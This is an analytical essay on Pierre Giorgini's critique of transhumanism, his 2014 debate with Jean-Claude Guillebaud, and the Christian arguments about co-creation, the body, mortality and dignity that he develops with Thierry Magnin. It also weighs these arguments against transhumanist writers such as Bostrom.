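# Pierre Giorgini's critique of transhumanism and his Christian view of the human person

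## Who Pierre Giorgini is and what he means by "augmented man"

Pierre Giorgini is a French telecommunications engineer and essayist who led the Catholic University of Lille from 2012 to 2020. Since 2014 he has written a series of books about the speed of technological change and its effects on people. He opposes transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits, including ageing and death. He wrote his most openly Christian book, on algorithms, with the theologian Thierry Magnin.

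Giorgini came to the subject from industry, and his way of arguing reflects that. He collects devices and examples, then asks what they mean. In a 2014 lecture he compared himself to the Facteur Cheval, a country postman who built a palace from stones he picked up on his rounds. Readers often have to reconstruct fixed definitions of his terms for themselves.

### From telecommunications to the rector's office

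Giorgini began his career training engineers. He directed a teaching and research department at the Institut National des Télécommunications near Paris, then founded ENIC, an engineering school that later became Telecom Lille, according to *Pierre Giorgini's conference*, Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France's profile of him for a public lecture. He went on to France Télécom, the national telephone company that is now Orange. IÉSEG School of Management's *New Rector at the Université Catholique de Lille* lists director of human resources among his posts there, and HEC Montréal's *President-Rector, Université Catholique de Lille* adds responsibility for developing skills across the group. Later he was *directeur délégué*, roughly deputy director, of innovation at Orange. These biographies don't date the company posts, but Giorgini said that about twenty years separated the human resources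 and innovation jobs.

He then headed ISEN, an engineering school within the Catholic University of Lille, and succeeded Thérèse Lebrun as head of the university on 28 June 2012. His successor has held the office since 1 September 2020, according to Université Catholique de Lille's *Patrick Scauflaire*.

Giorgini told the 2014 audience that, as personnel director, he would spend an hour of a job interview on the candidate's university record and often forget to fill in the boxes for human qualities and openness to art. Two decades later, when the rival operator Free was putting pressure on Orange, he and his colleagues started to look for candidates who had spent time abroad and had experience of art and of people unlike themselves. He concluded that machines will probably take over calculation and analysis, and that the value of human work is moving towards the ability to communicate with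 someone different.

During his rectorship, Lille also had a research chair on ethics and transhumanism, with funding from the regional council. The chair's seminar began its fourth yearly cycle in autumn 2018, according to Université Catholique de Lille's *Séminaire « Imaginaires technologiques »* (2018), which suggests it started around 2015. By 2019 the chair was called "Ethics, Technology and Transhumanisms". Institut Catholique de Lille (2021) describes it as one of four teams in a research unit called ETHICS, in which the T stands for transhumanism.

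Its researchers approached the topic more coolly than their rector did. Their 2018 programme treats transhumanism as one possible expression of a wider technological imagination. The following year's programme, Université Catholique de Lille's *Le transhumanisme* (2019), describes it as one of the most formidable questions in current technoscience (research in which knowing a thing and making it are now inseparable). The organisers invited doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to say whether transhumanism affects their daily work or is only a subject of media attention. Giorgini has since joined a different chair at Lille, on science, faith and integral ecology (the Catholic teaching that care for nature, society and the person is one task).

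### The books

The table gives Giorgini's main books. The descriptions of the earlier ones draw mostly on the summary he wrote in *La révolution contributive* (2021).

| Year | Title | Other contributors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *La transition fulgurante* | Writers from several disciplines, in the second part | The fast, linked change in technology, cooperation and the economy |
| 2016 | *La fulgurante recréation* | | A sequel, on creating anew amid that change |
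| 2016 | *Au crépuscule des lieux* | Bertrand Vergely (preface) | The loss of geographical, psychological and social places, and the building of new ones |
| 2018 | *La tentation d'Eugénie* | Aliocha Wald-Lasowski and Stanislas Deprez (co-authors), Paul Jorion (preface) | Technology as the answer to everything, including the making of posthumans |
| 2020 | *La crise de la joie* | | The loss of meaning and joy, and the new places where people recover them |
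| 2021 | *La révolution contributive* | Stanislas Deprez (commentaries), Jeremy Rifkin (preface) | How science itself is changing, and why it should give up mastery for alliance with nature |
| 2021 | *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme ?* | Thierry Magnin (co-author) | A Christian view of the ethics of algorithms |

Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France dates the book with Magnin to 2022, a year later than the table does.

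*La tentation d'Eugénie* is the Giorgini title that sounds most like a book about enhancement, because the name Eugénie resembles *eugénisme* (eugenics). Bayard published it in January 2018, and the Académie des sciences morales et politiques gave it a special prize that November. Université Catholique de Lille's press release, *Pierre Giorgini distingué pour La Tentation d’Eugénie* (2018), connects the book with artificial intelligence and transhumanism but does not explain its thesis.

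In *La révolution contributive*, Giorgini describes an attitude to the ecological crisis that he calls technolatry, the idolising of technology. People who hold it want to use more technology to solve problems that technology largely caused, and he thinks this would make the problems worse. His examples are diamond dust in the atmosphere to fight warming, giant dykes, desalinated seawater, artificial protein, and the transformation of humans into posthumans who could live with extreme heat, drought or polluted air. He says he debated this approach critically and at length in *La tentation d'Eugénie*, so that book does deal with enhancement. But the only kind of enhancement he names in this account is adaptation to a ruined environment, whereas transhumanists usually promise longer lives and sharper minds.

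It is reasonable to guess, but not certain, that he argued in 2018 exactly as he did in 2021. In the later book he gives two reasons for distrust. One is that a technology taken to its limits makes people dependent on it, because it pushes them to fit their behaviour to what machines can handle and so becomes indispensable. He writes that a general failure of the telecommunications networks would now cause millions of deaths, although the networks did not exist two centuries ago. He grants that they also save lives, for instance through the emergency medical service.

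His other reason is that nobody understands the whole physical, biological and social system, or how it will develop, as they would need to in order to apply global and irreversible remedies without risk. There are gaps in theory between one scale and the next, and chaos theory shows that a negligible error in the starting conditions can grow exponentially. He adds that even a unified science would be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of mastery.

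This is a serious argument against scattering diamond dust in the atmosphere, but a much weaker one against altering one person. Surgeons also work without a unified theory of everything, and they can often remove an implant that fails. Heritable genetic change is closer to the climate case because it passes to people who never agreed to it. Giorgini still groups these cases together, listing transhumanism, geoengineering, eugenics and the mastery of evolution as forms of a single flight forward.

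### Repair and enhancement

Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) defines the movement more fully. Transhumanists want to use the whole range of technologies, which they expect to merge, to modify the human constitution as well as the outside world. They expect stronger abilities, new faculties, and an end to infirmity, ageing and perhaps death. The resulting people would be posthumans, no longer human strictly speaking. The French *augmenté* is one translation of the English "enhanced", and French writers still argue about whether it is the right one.

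This merging is usually called NBIC convergence, after nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Transhumanists build on these four fields, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*. In 2014, Giorgini described a narrower convergence, in which nanotechnology brings electronics, biology and chemistry together at the scale of molecules. He did not include cognitive science.

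Repair, such as a cataract operation or an artificial leg, gives a person an ability that people ordinarily have. Enhancement extends abilities beyond what healing would restore. The Institut Diderot's list of transhumanist hopes includes both repair (ending infirmity) and enhancement (acquiring new faculties). That mixture makes the movement attractive and hard to criticise as a whole. Laurent Ulrich, then archbishop of Lille, asked when he opened the meeting at which Giorgini gave his lecture whether society would pass gently from "repaired man to augmented man".

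### The lecture of November 2014

The meeting was the 89th session of the Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic forum on social questions founded in 1904. It took place at Giorgini's university on 21–23 November 2014, and the proceedings, *L’homme et les technosciences, le défi* (2015), list him among its planners. He spoke on the opening morning alongside Jean-Claude Guillebaud, a journalist and essayist who thought him far too fond of technology. The published text, Giorgini and Guillebaud's *La transition fulgurante* (2014), has the same title as the first book.

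Giorgini argued that technoscience, human cooperation and the economy are changing together, each speeding up the others. He called this the *transition fulgurante*, or lightning transition. He announced seven technical factors but numbered only three of them in the printed text. A plausible reconstruction of the full list is digital power, augmented man, intelligent machines, virtual reality, 3D printing, nanotechnology (along with some genetic engineering) and connected objects.

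Giorgini calls digital power "the heart of the reactor". In 1962 a worldwide television broadcast had 27 minutes of airtime, he said, whereas one transatlantic cable could now carry ten million high-definition channels. The other factors feed on this growth and add to it. A micro-drone can fly only because of nano-batteries in its wings. An architect can design a building, print a small model almost immediately and rework it with other people. Objects that communicate can coordinate without a central controller, and Giorgini connects this technical change to a social one. He sees people moving towards what he calls meshed cooperation, in networks where every member both produces and receives and no centre is in charge. His examples include a Fiat car that 17,000 people in Brazil helped to design.

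The first combination he describes is "augmented, connected man". He calls this the mechanisation of man and gives two examples. The first is Google Glass, spectacles with a small screen that lays the whole internet over the wearer's view in real time. The second is a bionic arm that the brain controls directly and that also lets a person recognise the shape of what the hand is holding.

He also describes an opposite movement, the humanisation of machines. He reported that a Korean robot, available for 97,000 dollars a year, could do about 80% of a skilled worker's tasks, and that an American press agency was promising a business newspaper for 2020 that robots would write entirely, in an optimistic or pessimistic tone as the customer wished. He sees the two movements converging and cites Google's Calico programme as evidence that the convergence is deliberate.

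Calico does not support Giorgini's claim that people and machines are becoming alike. Google founded the company in 2013 to research the biology of ageing and age-related diseases, and it builds neither robots nor body-machine interfaces. Google was also investing in robotics and artificial intelligence at the time, as Giorgini notes, but he seems to have treated those investments as part of Calico. The company is relevant to transhumanism because longer life is one of the movement's central hopes, but it pursues that goal through cell biology and drugs. Without Calico, Giorgini's claim rests on his reading of separate trends.

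His account of the arm also conflates two techniques. He mentions myoelectric signals, which come from muscles. With an arm that reads these signals, the brain acts only through the muscles left in the limb, whereas direct brain control needs electrodes on or inside the head. Feeling an object's shape requires a separate signal from the hand back to the wearer.

A bigger difficulty is that the glasses and the arm do different things for their users. The glasses give someone with ordinary eyesight something no human eye provides, while the arm gives an amputee part of what other people already have. The usual distinction between enhancing an ability and restoring one would count only the glasses as augmentation, but Giorgini does not draw it in the lecture. He probably groups the two because both are "connected", in that a machine sits between a person and the world and exchanges signals with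 the body. On this reading, his "augmented man" is anyone who perceives or acts through such a machine. The term is wider than enhancement because it includes prostheses, and narrower because neither of his examples involves a drug or a genetic change.

Sorting by technique has some merit, because engineers can use the same parts for both purposes, and a method that starts in medicine may later be used outside it. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a display in one lens, together with a wristband that reads electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, much as many artificial arms do. In a medical use of direct brain control, Neuralink put its first implant into a paralysed man in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor on a screen.

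"Augmented man" in this sense is too broad a category for moral judgement, though, because it includes both the amputee and the buyer of a gadget. Judging each device separately would not help either, since glasses that caption speech are a convenience for one wearer and close to a repair for a deaf one. A moral judgement has to consider who is using the device and for what.

In the lecture, Giorgini listed augmented man alongside virtual reality and connected objects, without condemning it. Afterwards, when Guillebaud had attacked the transhumanists by name, Giorgini replied that on transhumanism he was pushing for "a virulent denunciation" of what is being prepared, and for the will to go and look at it. He thus uses "augmented man" to describe a change already under way, and transhumanism is the project he rejects. He did not tell his audience at what point one becomes the other.

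## What "recreation" means, and whether Giorgini is too friendly to technology

Someone who knows that Giorgini writes about augmented man might take the title of his second book, *La fulgurante recréation*, to mean a lightning-fast remaking of human beings. It almost certainly means something else. Université Catholique de Lille gives the full subtitle as *De nouveaux lieux et sentiers pour la réinvention du monde*, "new places and paths for reinventing the world". On this reading, what people create anew is the world they share: their institutions, workplaces and ways of cooperating. (The same press release misprints the title as *récréation*, which usually means a school playtime.)

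The evidence for the book's argument consists of its subtitle and Giorgini's remarks elsewhere, so any account based on it is a reconstruction. He told the Lille audience in November 2014 that a second volume was on the way. The 2016 book is presumably that volume, because the university advises people to read *La transition fulgurante* first. The authorship is also slightly unclear, because one record in the university's library lists *La fulgurante recréation* (2016) under Giorgini and Vaillant, while the entry for the printed book names Giorgini alone.

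In the foreword to *La révolution contributive*, Giorgini says his first two books both describe a worldwide upheaval with two sources, a powerful technical transition and the mass emergence of meshed cooperation. He calls the result an anthropological revolution, so he expects human beings to change. But in this summary they change because they work together differently with new tools, and he does not mention redesigned bodies.

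He also uses "places" broadly, and in 2021 he counts even an internet community as one. He says his next book on the theme and *La crise de la joie* presented "third places" for the reinvention of the world, which is nearly the wording of the 2016 subtitle. In ordinary usage, a third place is somewhere other than home or work, such as a café or a shared workshop.

Giorgini set up places of this kind at Lille. Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France describes them as learning spaces that teachers, students and businesses support. Jeremy Rifkin, the American essayist who wrote the preface to *La révolution contributive*, says that students learn in teams and have to share what they know with each other. He also says that teachers work across disciplines, that students volunteer with local firms and charities, and that the university has solar power and can disconnect from the grid. Rifkin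 worked with Giorgini and calls the results extraordinary, but he offers no measure of whether students learned more.

### Meshed cooperation

All this depends on the mesh working as Giorgini hopes. In the text he and Guillebaud published from the 2014 session, he describes a mesh as a pattern in which every member has the same status, and contrasts it with three older patterns. In a tree or pyramid, authority runs from the top down. In a star, a centre coordinates a periphery. The third pattern, which a company's quality plan follows, is a flow with a supplier at one end and a customer at the other. Giorgini thinks these older patterns shaped the thinking of the second industrial revolution and still shape management and much of society.

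Giorgini starts with objects. Thousands of driverless vehicles with two, four or six seats might replace public transport because they could coordinate among themselves. Households might produce and store their own energy and balance it over a smart grid, an idea he takes from Rifkin.

He then turns to people, who join up through crowdfunding to invest in a project and support its development, sometimes with no intermediary, much as villagers might organise a game of boules on the square. The Brazilian Fiat is another example. Students study cases together, and barter groups and local currencies let people trade in new ways. Technology makes these habits easier, and the habits make the technology indispensable. His example is the telephone. People once opposed it for fear that families would stop meeting on Sundays, and now they can hardly do without it. In 2014 he used this loop mostly to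 explain why change is so fast, but by 2021 he was treating the dependence as a reason for distrust.

His two best-known examples fit the model badly. The Fiat was the Mio, a concept car that the company showed in São Paulo in 2010. Contributors sent in ideas through Fiat's website, and Fiat's staff sorted them and built the car. Crowdfunding usually goes through a platform that selects projects, sets terms and takes a commission. Although the contributors may be equal to one another, they are not equal to the site's owner. Bitcoin, which he also mentions, comes closer to a real mesh because no company controls its ledger.

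Giorgini does admit that removing intermediaries carries a serious risk. They make it possible to regulate and to set standards that protect the most fragile, and that protection may disappear with them. Someone who lends directly to a stranger, for instance, lacks the deposit insurance that covers a saver if a French bank fails. Giorgini told his audience that this raises questions but didn't pursue them.

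The poor fit of his examples is good news here, because crowdfunding platforms are intermediaries and so can be regulated. France began to regulate them in October 2014, a month before he spoke, and capped how much one person could lend to one project. A true mesh would be much harder to regulate.

The audience also asked whether this sharing would reduce VAT revenue, and so the money available for redistribution. Giorgini answered that modern societies had delegated the production of many goods and services to the state and the market, and that households were now taking some of it back. Communities of "economic resilience" could soften the effects of crises, and a new balance might form between them and taxation. The state would keep its core functions, but it should support what emerges instead of imposing solutions on citizens from above. He did not say who would pay for the weakest if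 tax revenue fell. Mutual help also works best for people who already belong to a group with the means to provide it.

### Guillebaud's objections

Jean-Claude Guillebaud, who spoke next, said he felt great fraternity with Giorgini but also disagreed with him strongly. Guillebaud had helped about fifty researchers write the *Manifeste convivialiste* (2013), and he summed up its position as that society should decide which technologies it wants, and never the reverse. Giorgini's first book praises the manifesto, but Guillebaud wondered whether Giorgini had read it properly. He told him that, despite his calls for moderation, he was "infinitely more technophile" than he admitted.

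Judging by the lecture, the criticism that Giorgini is too friendly to technology is fair. He describes a visit to a research centre in Grenoble where inventions seemed to jump like popcorn, and he mostly mentions his worries in asides between devices. But he never claims that technology will solve every human problem, the claim for which Guillebaud criticizes the people he calls techno-prophets.

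Guillebaud then borrowed a line that he attributed to Mark Twain, about a man with a head like a hammer who sees every problem as a nail. He counted at least five upheavals under way at once:

- the West's loss of its central position after four centuries of domination;
- a globalised economy that escapes part of democratic control;
- the digital revolution;
- genetics, which changes how people relate to procreation;
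- the ecological crisis.

He said Giorgini had covered only one of them. That is a little harsh, because the lecture also covers economic change and touches on genetics. But Giorgini's focus on technology is easy to see when he turns to ecology, which he treats mostly as an occasion for inventions, such as micro-algae that would capture carbon dioxide and yield fuel, or a house printed from salvaged materials.

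Guillebaud's most serious complaint was that Giorgini left out power, domination and violence, against which Christians ought sometimes to revolt. As an example, he said that Giorgini mentions a 2002 American report on NBIC convergence but not its results, which he said were the idea of the singularity (a point at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding) and a movement of techno-prophets. The idea did not come from the report, since the writer Vernor Vinge had popularised it in 1993, but Guillebaud's complaint about power does not depend on where the idea came from.

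Guillebaud illustrated the stakes with a remark he attributed to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Asked what he would do with everyone else if he could produce 1,000 or 100,000 augmented people, Moravec reportedly replied that the dinosaurs had disappeared too. Guillebaud did not say where or when Moravec said this, so we have only his word for it. Moravec did argue in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would succeed humanity, but that is different from augmented people replacing everyone else. Still, the story raises the question of what happens to people who do not get the devices Giorgini lists, which his list leaves out.

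Guillebaud also said that science has to be self-critical, modest, and independent of princes and money, and that today's scientism meets none of these conditions. He argued that investors' hopes of a return now drive the big research programmes more than the wish to know does.

He also accused Giorgini of accepting *déprise*, or letting go, an attitude he associated with the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. He said Hottois wanted people to give up thinking in the face of technological research and development. Technology would then become what Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, called a process without a subject, running by itself with nobody deciding where it should go.

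### Giorgini's replies

Giorgini answered that he agreed with almost everything, and that either he had written very badly or the book had not conveyed his ideas clearly enough. He called for a "virulent denunciation" of transhumanism, though he gave no reasons for it on this occasion. This call shows that he does not sympathize with the techno-prophets, but it is a much weaker answer to the charge of technophilia, because a person can detest the idea of posthumans and still expect too much of networks and 3D printers.

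Giorgini said of the upheavals missing from the book that it offered one man's view at one moment, biased and incomplete, so that others could fill the gaps and develop their own thinking. This is a decent defence for leaving out geopolitics, which a specialist can add later. It works badly for leaving out power, because his own examples already involve it, and whether 17,000 people "co-designed" a car depends on who made the final decisions.

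Giorgini was most convincing on letting go. He said he had seen the damage that bosses do when they prescribe everything in advance and treat people as tools. He tells managers to let go, meaning that they should change the kind of control they exercise, not that they should let just anything happen. This is sensible advice for managers, and it answers the charge of passivity. But Guillebaud was worried about research and industry. A manager who gives staff more freedom can still check the results and step in. Nobody has that kind of control over technological research as a whole, and Giorgini did not say who should.

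Giorgini gave almost no answer to the objection about power. He came closest in the discussion afterwards, when he granted that meshed cooperation is a risk as well as an opportunity once it is in the hands of "big data". He also told a story about a young man who had asked him what could be done about Google, and who thought that Europe and the government must act. When Giorgini asked which search engine he used, the young man said Google.

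Giorgini concluded from this that people have to become more aware of the combined effect of their everyday acts, while continuing to vote. He also argued that people don't have to be perfectly consistent to act. Someone who still owns a car can do something for the environment, and if everyone does a little, he said, we can transform the world. Guillebaud, surprisingly, reached a similar conclusion. He recommended the fable of the hummingbird that does its part, which he took from the farmer and writer Pierre Rabhi, and hoped that citizens would take decisions back from technoscience and financiers in this way.

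But the young man had a point. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which cost it more than 26 billion dollars in 2021. Users can switch, but most keep the default, and challenging the contracts took a court case. Daily choices probably matter most where alternatives are easy to find, or where those choices build support for a law.

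Giorgini's later writing is much less friendly to technology. In *La révolution contributive* he concedes that the early internet enthusiasts' great dream of more diversity and a greater awareness of the common good has not come true, although he sees some progress. Technical systems, including recent AI, still standardise people and steer them towards the most probable behaviour. The English edition, *The Contributory Revolution* (2021), has sections on "the suicidal race to technical intensity" and the "technological bluff", Ellul's phrase. But Giorgini has not given up on networks, and in the same book he considers blockchains as a step towards neighbours trading energy directly.

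He also comes closer to addressing power when he quotes the anthropologist Paul Jorion, who thinks a society cannot protect what should be off limits to technology while it confuses price with value and has no ethical regulation beyond individual behaviour. Jorion adds that technological, economic and state domination already puts pressure on that behaviour. If Jorion is right, Giorgini's 2014 advice about daily choices cannot be enough.

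By then Giorgini had widened meshed cooperation into a general model he calls "endocontributive", in which the intelligence of a system is spread among its parts rather than imposed from outside. The philosopher Stanislas Deprez, in his commentary on the book, compares this with the stateless societies that the anthropologist Pierre Clastres studied in the Americas. Their chiefs could not command anyone, but the group as a whole constrained each member and marked that constraint on the bodies of the young in initiation rites that Deprez describes as real torture. Deprez uses the comparison to illustrate the model, but it also supports Guillebaud, because a network with no one in charge can still dominate the people in it.

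## The person as co-creator: dignity, the body, death and vulnerability

Giorgini denounced transhumanism in 2014 without giving his reasons. The best place to look for them is *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme?* (Bayard, 2021), which he wrote with Thierry Magnin, a physicist and priest who has led the Catholic University of Lyon. A Brazilian edition, *Entrando na civilização de algoritmos*, followed in 2022. The book is about algorithms, and none of its chapter headings mentions transhumanism. But several concern co-creation, the body, death and the Covenant (the biblical bond between God and humanity), and together these suggest an argument against transhumanism.

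| Step in the argument | Basis in the book |
|---|---|
| God made humans in his image, as co-creators. | Documented. One heading states it, and another calls for taking the human co-creator seriously. |
| Making things therefore belongs to the human calling. | A reconstruction, though it fits the authors' wish for a positive and "proactive" ethics. |
| Humans receive creation and share it within the Covenant, so their power over it has limits. | Partly documented. A heading calls the Covenant the source of all ethical discernment, but the step from there to limits is a reconstruction. |
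| The body and mortality belong to the person. | A reconstruction from a heading about people's relation to the body and to death. |
| A project that treats them as defects to be engineered away mistakes what a person is. | A reconstruction. |

Giorgini used the word "co-create" about work before he used it theologically in his book with Magnin. In his published 2014 discussion with Guillebaud, he said that becoming an engineer had made him feel he was co-creating value for society, and that he thought people were losing this feeling. In the book with Magnin, the word means that human making has a place in God's own work.

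Magnin has since developed this idea on his own in *Quelques repères de la pensée sociale chrétienne devant la révolution numérique* (2024). He places digital technology within a theology of continuous creation, in which God did not finish the world once and for all. For Magnin, this creation includes the influence of human beings on the evolution of nature and on their own evolution. Anyone who accepts this view cannot object to transhumanists merely for wanting humans to change themselves.

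The limits have to come from the Covenant. In the Bible, God makes promises to people and asks something of them in return, so what they receive comes with conditions, and others also have a claim on it. In *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme*, the theologian Paulo Rodrigues (2019) shows how a Christian might derive restraint from this. In Genesis, God limits his own power by resting on the seventh day, and forbids humans to eat from one tree. Because people are made in his image, they should also hold back, as stewards of a creation they do not own. Rodrigues's reasoning does not prove what Giorgini thinks. In 2014, Guillebaud, not Giorgini, called Christianity a limit that will prevent transgressions.

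Magnin's 2024 article also gives a fuller account of the person, using an old Christian scheme of body, soul and spirit. The soul is roughly the mind with its emotions, and the spirit is a person's openness to God. Magnin contrasts digital technosciences that reduce humans to machines with recent findings in the life sciences about how biology, psychology and spiritual practice affect one another. He thinks these findings resonate with the Christian scheme, though he does not want to merge the life sciences with theology.

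"Resonate" is about as strong a word as the evidence supports. A materialist also expects changes in the mind to go with changes in the body, so the findings do not show that anyone has a spirit. They do give engineers a reason for caution, because altering one part of such a connected system may disturb another.

Márcio Fabri dos Anjos, a Brazilian bioethicist, puts the case for fragility most plainly in his foreword to the Brazilian edition, where he writes that people need time, particular surroundings and even frailties to form their own identities. Magnin had worked on a related theme in *Prendre soin de l'humain « robuste et vulnérable » au temps des technosciences* ("Caring for the 'robust and vulnerable' human in the age of technosciences", 2017). He does not conclude that doctors should leave vulnerability untreated, and *De la robustesse du cyborg à la vulnérabilité de l'humain*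 (2018) describes the success of neuroprostheses, electronic chips implanted to treat malfunctioning areas of the brain, and the hopes they raise in medicine.

### Why agnostics might agree

Giorgini and Magnin write as Christians, but they say in their preface that their approach will "probably" interest people outside the Christian world too, because Christian anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is, has turned into an agnostic humanism in the West. They presumably mean that agnostics gave up belief in God but kept some conclusions it once supported, such as the equal worth of every person.

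This is partly true as history, but an agnostic who believes in equal worth may still see no reason to believe in the Covenant, which is the part of the argument that sets the limits. Transhumanists can claim the same intellectual ancestry. In a master's thesis in theology at Louvain, *Existe-t-il une version du transhumanisme compatible avec le christianisme ?*, De Wolf (2023) quotes Gilbert Hottois, who described transhumanism as religious and secular humanism that has absorbed the technological revolutions. If Hottois is right, the preface's argument gives agnostics as much reason to accept transhumanism as to accept Christian ethics.

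Dos Anjos makes a more modest claim. He calls the choice of Christian theology largely practical and says it excludes nobody, so people of other faiths and non-believers can adopt the resulting ethics and add to it. This claim is easier to accept because it leaves agnostics free to ask for a separate reason for each limit.

### If humans are co-creators, why stop?

If God made humans to create, it seems odd to forbid them to improve themselves. Giorgini and Magnin discuss two thinkers who disagree about this.

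Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought that evolution had moved from matter to life to thought and was still under way. He believed human minds were forming a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the planet, which would converge on Christ. The book's heading on him lists the growth of love, people's becoming more fully themselves, and their coming together as parts of this process. Teilhard believed that true union makes people more distinct from one another, and Giorgini hopes meshed cooperation will do the same. The idea is attractive because it gives a way to judge inventions, by whether they leave people more loving and more themselves.

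But several transhumanists also appeal to Teilhard, as De Wolf notes, and they have some justification. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard wrote that humanity had so far let its biology develop at random, and he called for a "nobly human form of eugenics". He therefore offers little support for the view that co-creators must stop short of redesigning themselves.

Jacques Ellul makes a case for restraint, but he also challenges the idea that humans are co-creators. *Théologie et technique*, published in 2014, twenty years after his death, defends an ethics of "non-power", which means choosing not to do something one is able to do. In an earlier essay on Genesis, Ellul argued that God's creation was complete and perfect, which left humans nothing to finish by technical means. In his view, technology belongs to the world after the fall. If he is right, humans are not co-creators, at least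 not as engineers.

Giorgini and Magnin therefore cannot accept everything in both Teilhard and Ellul. They probably keep Teilhard's confidence that creation continues and Ellul's advice to hold back. The two are compatible, because someone can have a real power and a duty to leave part of it unused, but combining them still requires a rule for deciding which part.

Rodrigues comes closest to offering one. He argues that God created humans as creators, but that freedom means acting in line with an essence they did not give themselves. He distinguishes two Greek words for limit. A *horos* is a border that people can cross in either direction, whereas a *peras* is an end point they can reach but not pass. He says transhumanists confuse the two. The distinction is clear enough, but it is not enough to work out which limits are which. A doctor in 1800 might well have thought that many children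 would always die in infancy. Treating an eighty-year lifespan as fixed could be the same kind of mistake, and ruling that out would require some independent knowledge of the human essence.

Some theologians think that no such stopping point exists, or that it lies much further on. According to De Wolf, most theologians see transhumanism and Christianity as incompatible, but several English-speaking ones find notable similarities. Ten of them and two scientists contributed to *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), a collection edited by Ronald Cole-Turner. According to its cover text, Christian belief has deep affinities with the transhumanists' yearnings, if not with their methods. One contributor, Gerald McKenny, points out that therapy and enhancement are notoriously hard to tell apart, so a rule that allows only therapy would be difficult to apply.

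Tradition partly supports these theologians. Dante coined the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happens to him as he rises to heaven. Even Rodrigues, a severe critic of transhumanism, recalls that early Christian writers described salvation as a share in God's life, and he grants that this is a form of "augmentation". He objects that people can receive it only as a gift and not manufacture it.

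A Christian transhumanist can reply that God often gives through human hands. Christians thank God for bread that a baker made and for a recovery that a surgeon brought about. The idea of the person as co-creator supports this reply, since it implies that human work is a normal channel for God's gifts. So the idea does not rule out enhancement by itself, and the case against enhancement depends mostly on what the body and death are.

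### The body and death

Christians have a particular reason to care about the body, because they believe God took on human flesh. Rodrigues quotes the early Christian writer Tertullian, who called the flesh the hinge of salvation, and adds that the resurrection involves the body too. These beliefs are a strong objection to mind uploading, the proposal to copy the contents of a brain into a computer. Nick Bostrom, one of transhumanism's founding writers, has listed mind uploading among the movement's interests. The objection has little force against a drug that improves memory, since whoever takes it still lives in a body.

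Mortality is harder to fit into a Christian view of the person. Christians believe that the risen will still be persons and will never die again, and Paul calls death the last enemy. So mortality cannot be essential to being a person, and at most it is a feature of persons in their present life.

De Wolf distinguishes amortality from immortality. An amortal person would go on living, whereas the immortality Christians hope for comes after death. For Rodrigues, eternal life is a relationship with God, while biological immortality would be only an endless succession of moments and would leave people as finite as before. He thinks those who try to seize it for themselves repeat the old temptation to be gods without God.

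On this view, the mistake is to expect technology to supply what only God can give. That is a reason to reject the transhumanist hope of defeating death, but not to oppose longer lives. The transhumanist philosopher Max More has written an article arguing that Catholics should support life extension.

### Dignity, in Bostrom and in recent Vatican texts

The last step in the table needs more than this, because it is the claim that transhumanists are wrong about what a person is. Many critics make this point in terms of dignity, which they fear posthumans would lack. Bostrom answered them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), where he distinguishes dignity as a moral status that everyone has equally and cannot lose from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility that people have to different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans should lack either.

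Bostrom also rejects the argument that people should accept human nature as a gift. He says that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, such as cancer, dementia and ageing. He adds that tools and institutions have already made people's lives very different from those of hunter-gatherers, and nobody thinks people have lost their dignity as a result.

Christians can agree with a surprising amount of this. The International Theological Commission, whose theologians advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, holds in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) that human dignity is a free gift that nobody constructs or acquires. If people do not earn their dignity through their abilities, an enhanced person would keep it, and so would everyone else.

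The real disagreement is about dignity as excellence. Talk of higher and lower dignity is harmless when it praises someone's character, but it becomes dangerous if employers or governments start to rank people by memory or lifespan. The remark about dinosaurs that Guillebaud attributed to Moravec shows where such ranking could lead. Bostrom thinks laws can protect people of very unequal abilities, as they already do, but states' past treatment of disabled people suggests this protection is less secure than he hopes.

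The Commission uses disability as one of its tests. Its members do not think that God directly wills congenital disabilities, yet they call disability an inescapable part of a disabled person's identity and a possible source of wisdom and beauty. They rightly admit that the subject needs much more thought. They leave unclear, for example, what a person born deaf should make of an implant that would let her hear.

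They are firmer about transhumanism, whose quest for immortality they see as a naive and arrogant presumption. They write that humanity needs a saving relationship, not "an evolutionary leap". But they also say that people must not resign themselves to every limitation, and that humans can reshape nature as stewards, in accordance with its laws. This is close to the co-creator argument and has the same difficulty about where to stop.

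A year earlier, two Vatican departments had compared artificial and human intelligence in *Antiqua et nova* (2025) and offered guidelines for keeping AI consistent with human dignity. They too treat technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation, but they were writing mainly about machines, so they add little on whether people may alter their own bodies. Both texts came out after Giorgini and Magnin's book, so they are evidence of how Catholic thinking has developed, not of Giorgini's own opinions.

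### A treatment that slows ageing

Researchers have lengthened the lives of mice by up to about a quarter with the drug rapamycin. If a much stronger drug halved the speed of human ageing from the age of thirty, a woman of ninety would have roughly the body of a sixty-year-old today. Someone who would otherwise have died at eighty-five might live to about 140, or a little less, because the extra years would bring more risk of a fatal accident.

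Accepting vulnerability is compatible with this, since she would still grow old, depend on other people and die. Every human life includes some vulnerability, and dos Anjos may well be right that people need some of it to mature, but neither claim shows that they need as much as they have now. If Giorgini and Magnin object to anything here, it should be to the hope of never dying. Only some users would have that hope, and a regulator can hardly license a drug according to what its users hope for.

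Vaccines are a useful comparison because almost everyone in this debate accepts them. Doctors give them to healthy people, who gain a new immunity, so vaccines arguably go beyond healing. One difference is that a vaccine usually prevents a single infectious disease, while ageing happens to everyone and raises the risk of most fatal illnesses. This difference probably does not matter morally. Few people would object to a pill that prevented heart disease, or to others that prevented cancer and dementia, and someone who took them all would get much of what the ageing drug offers.

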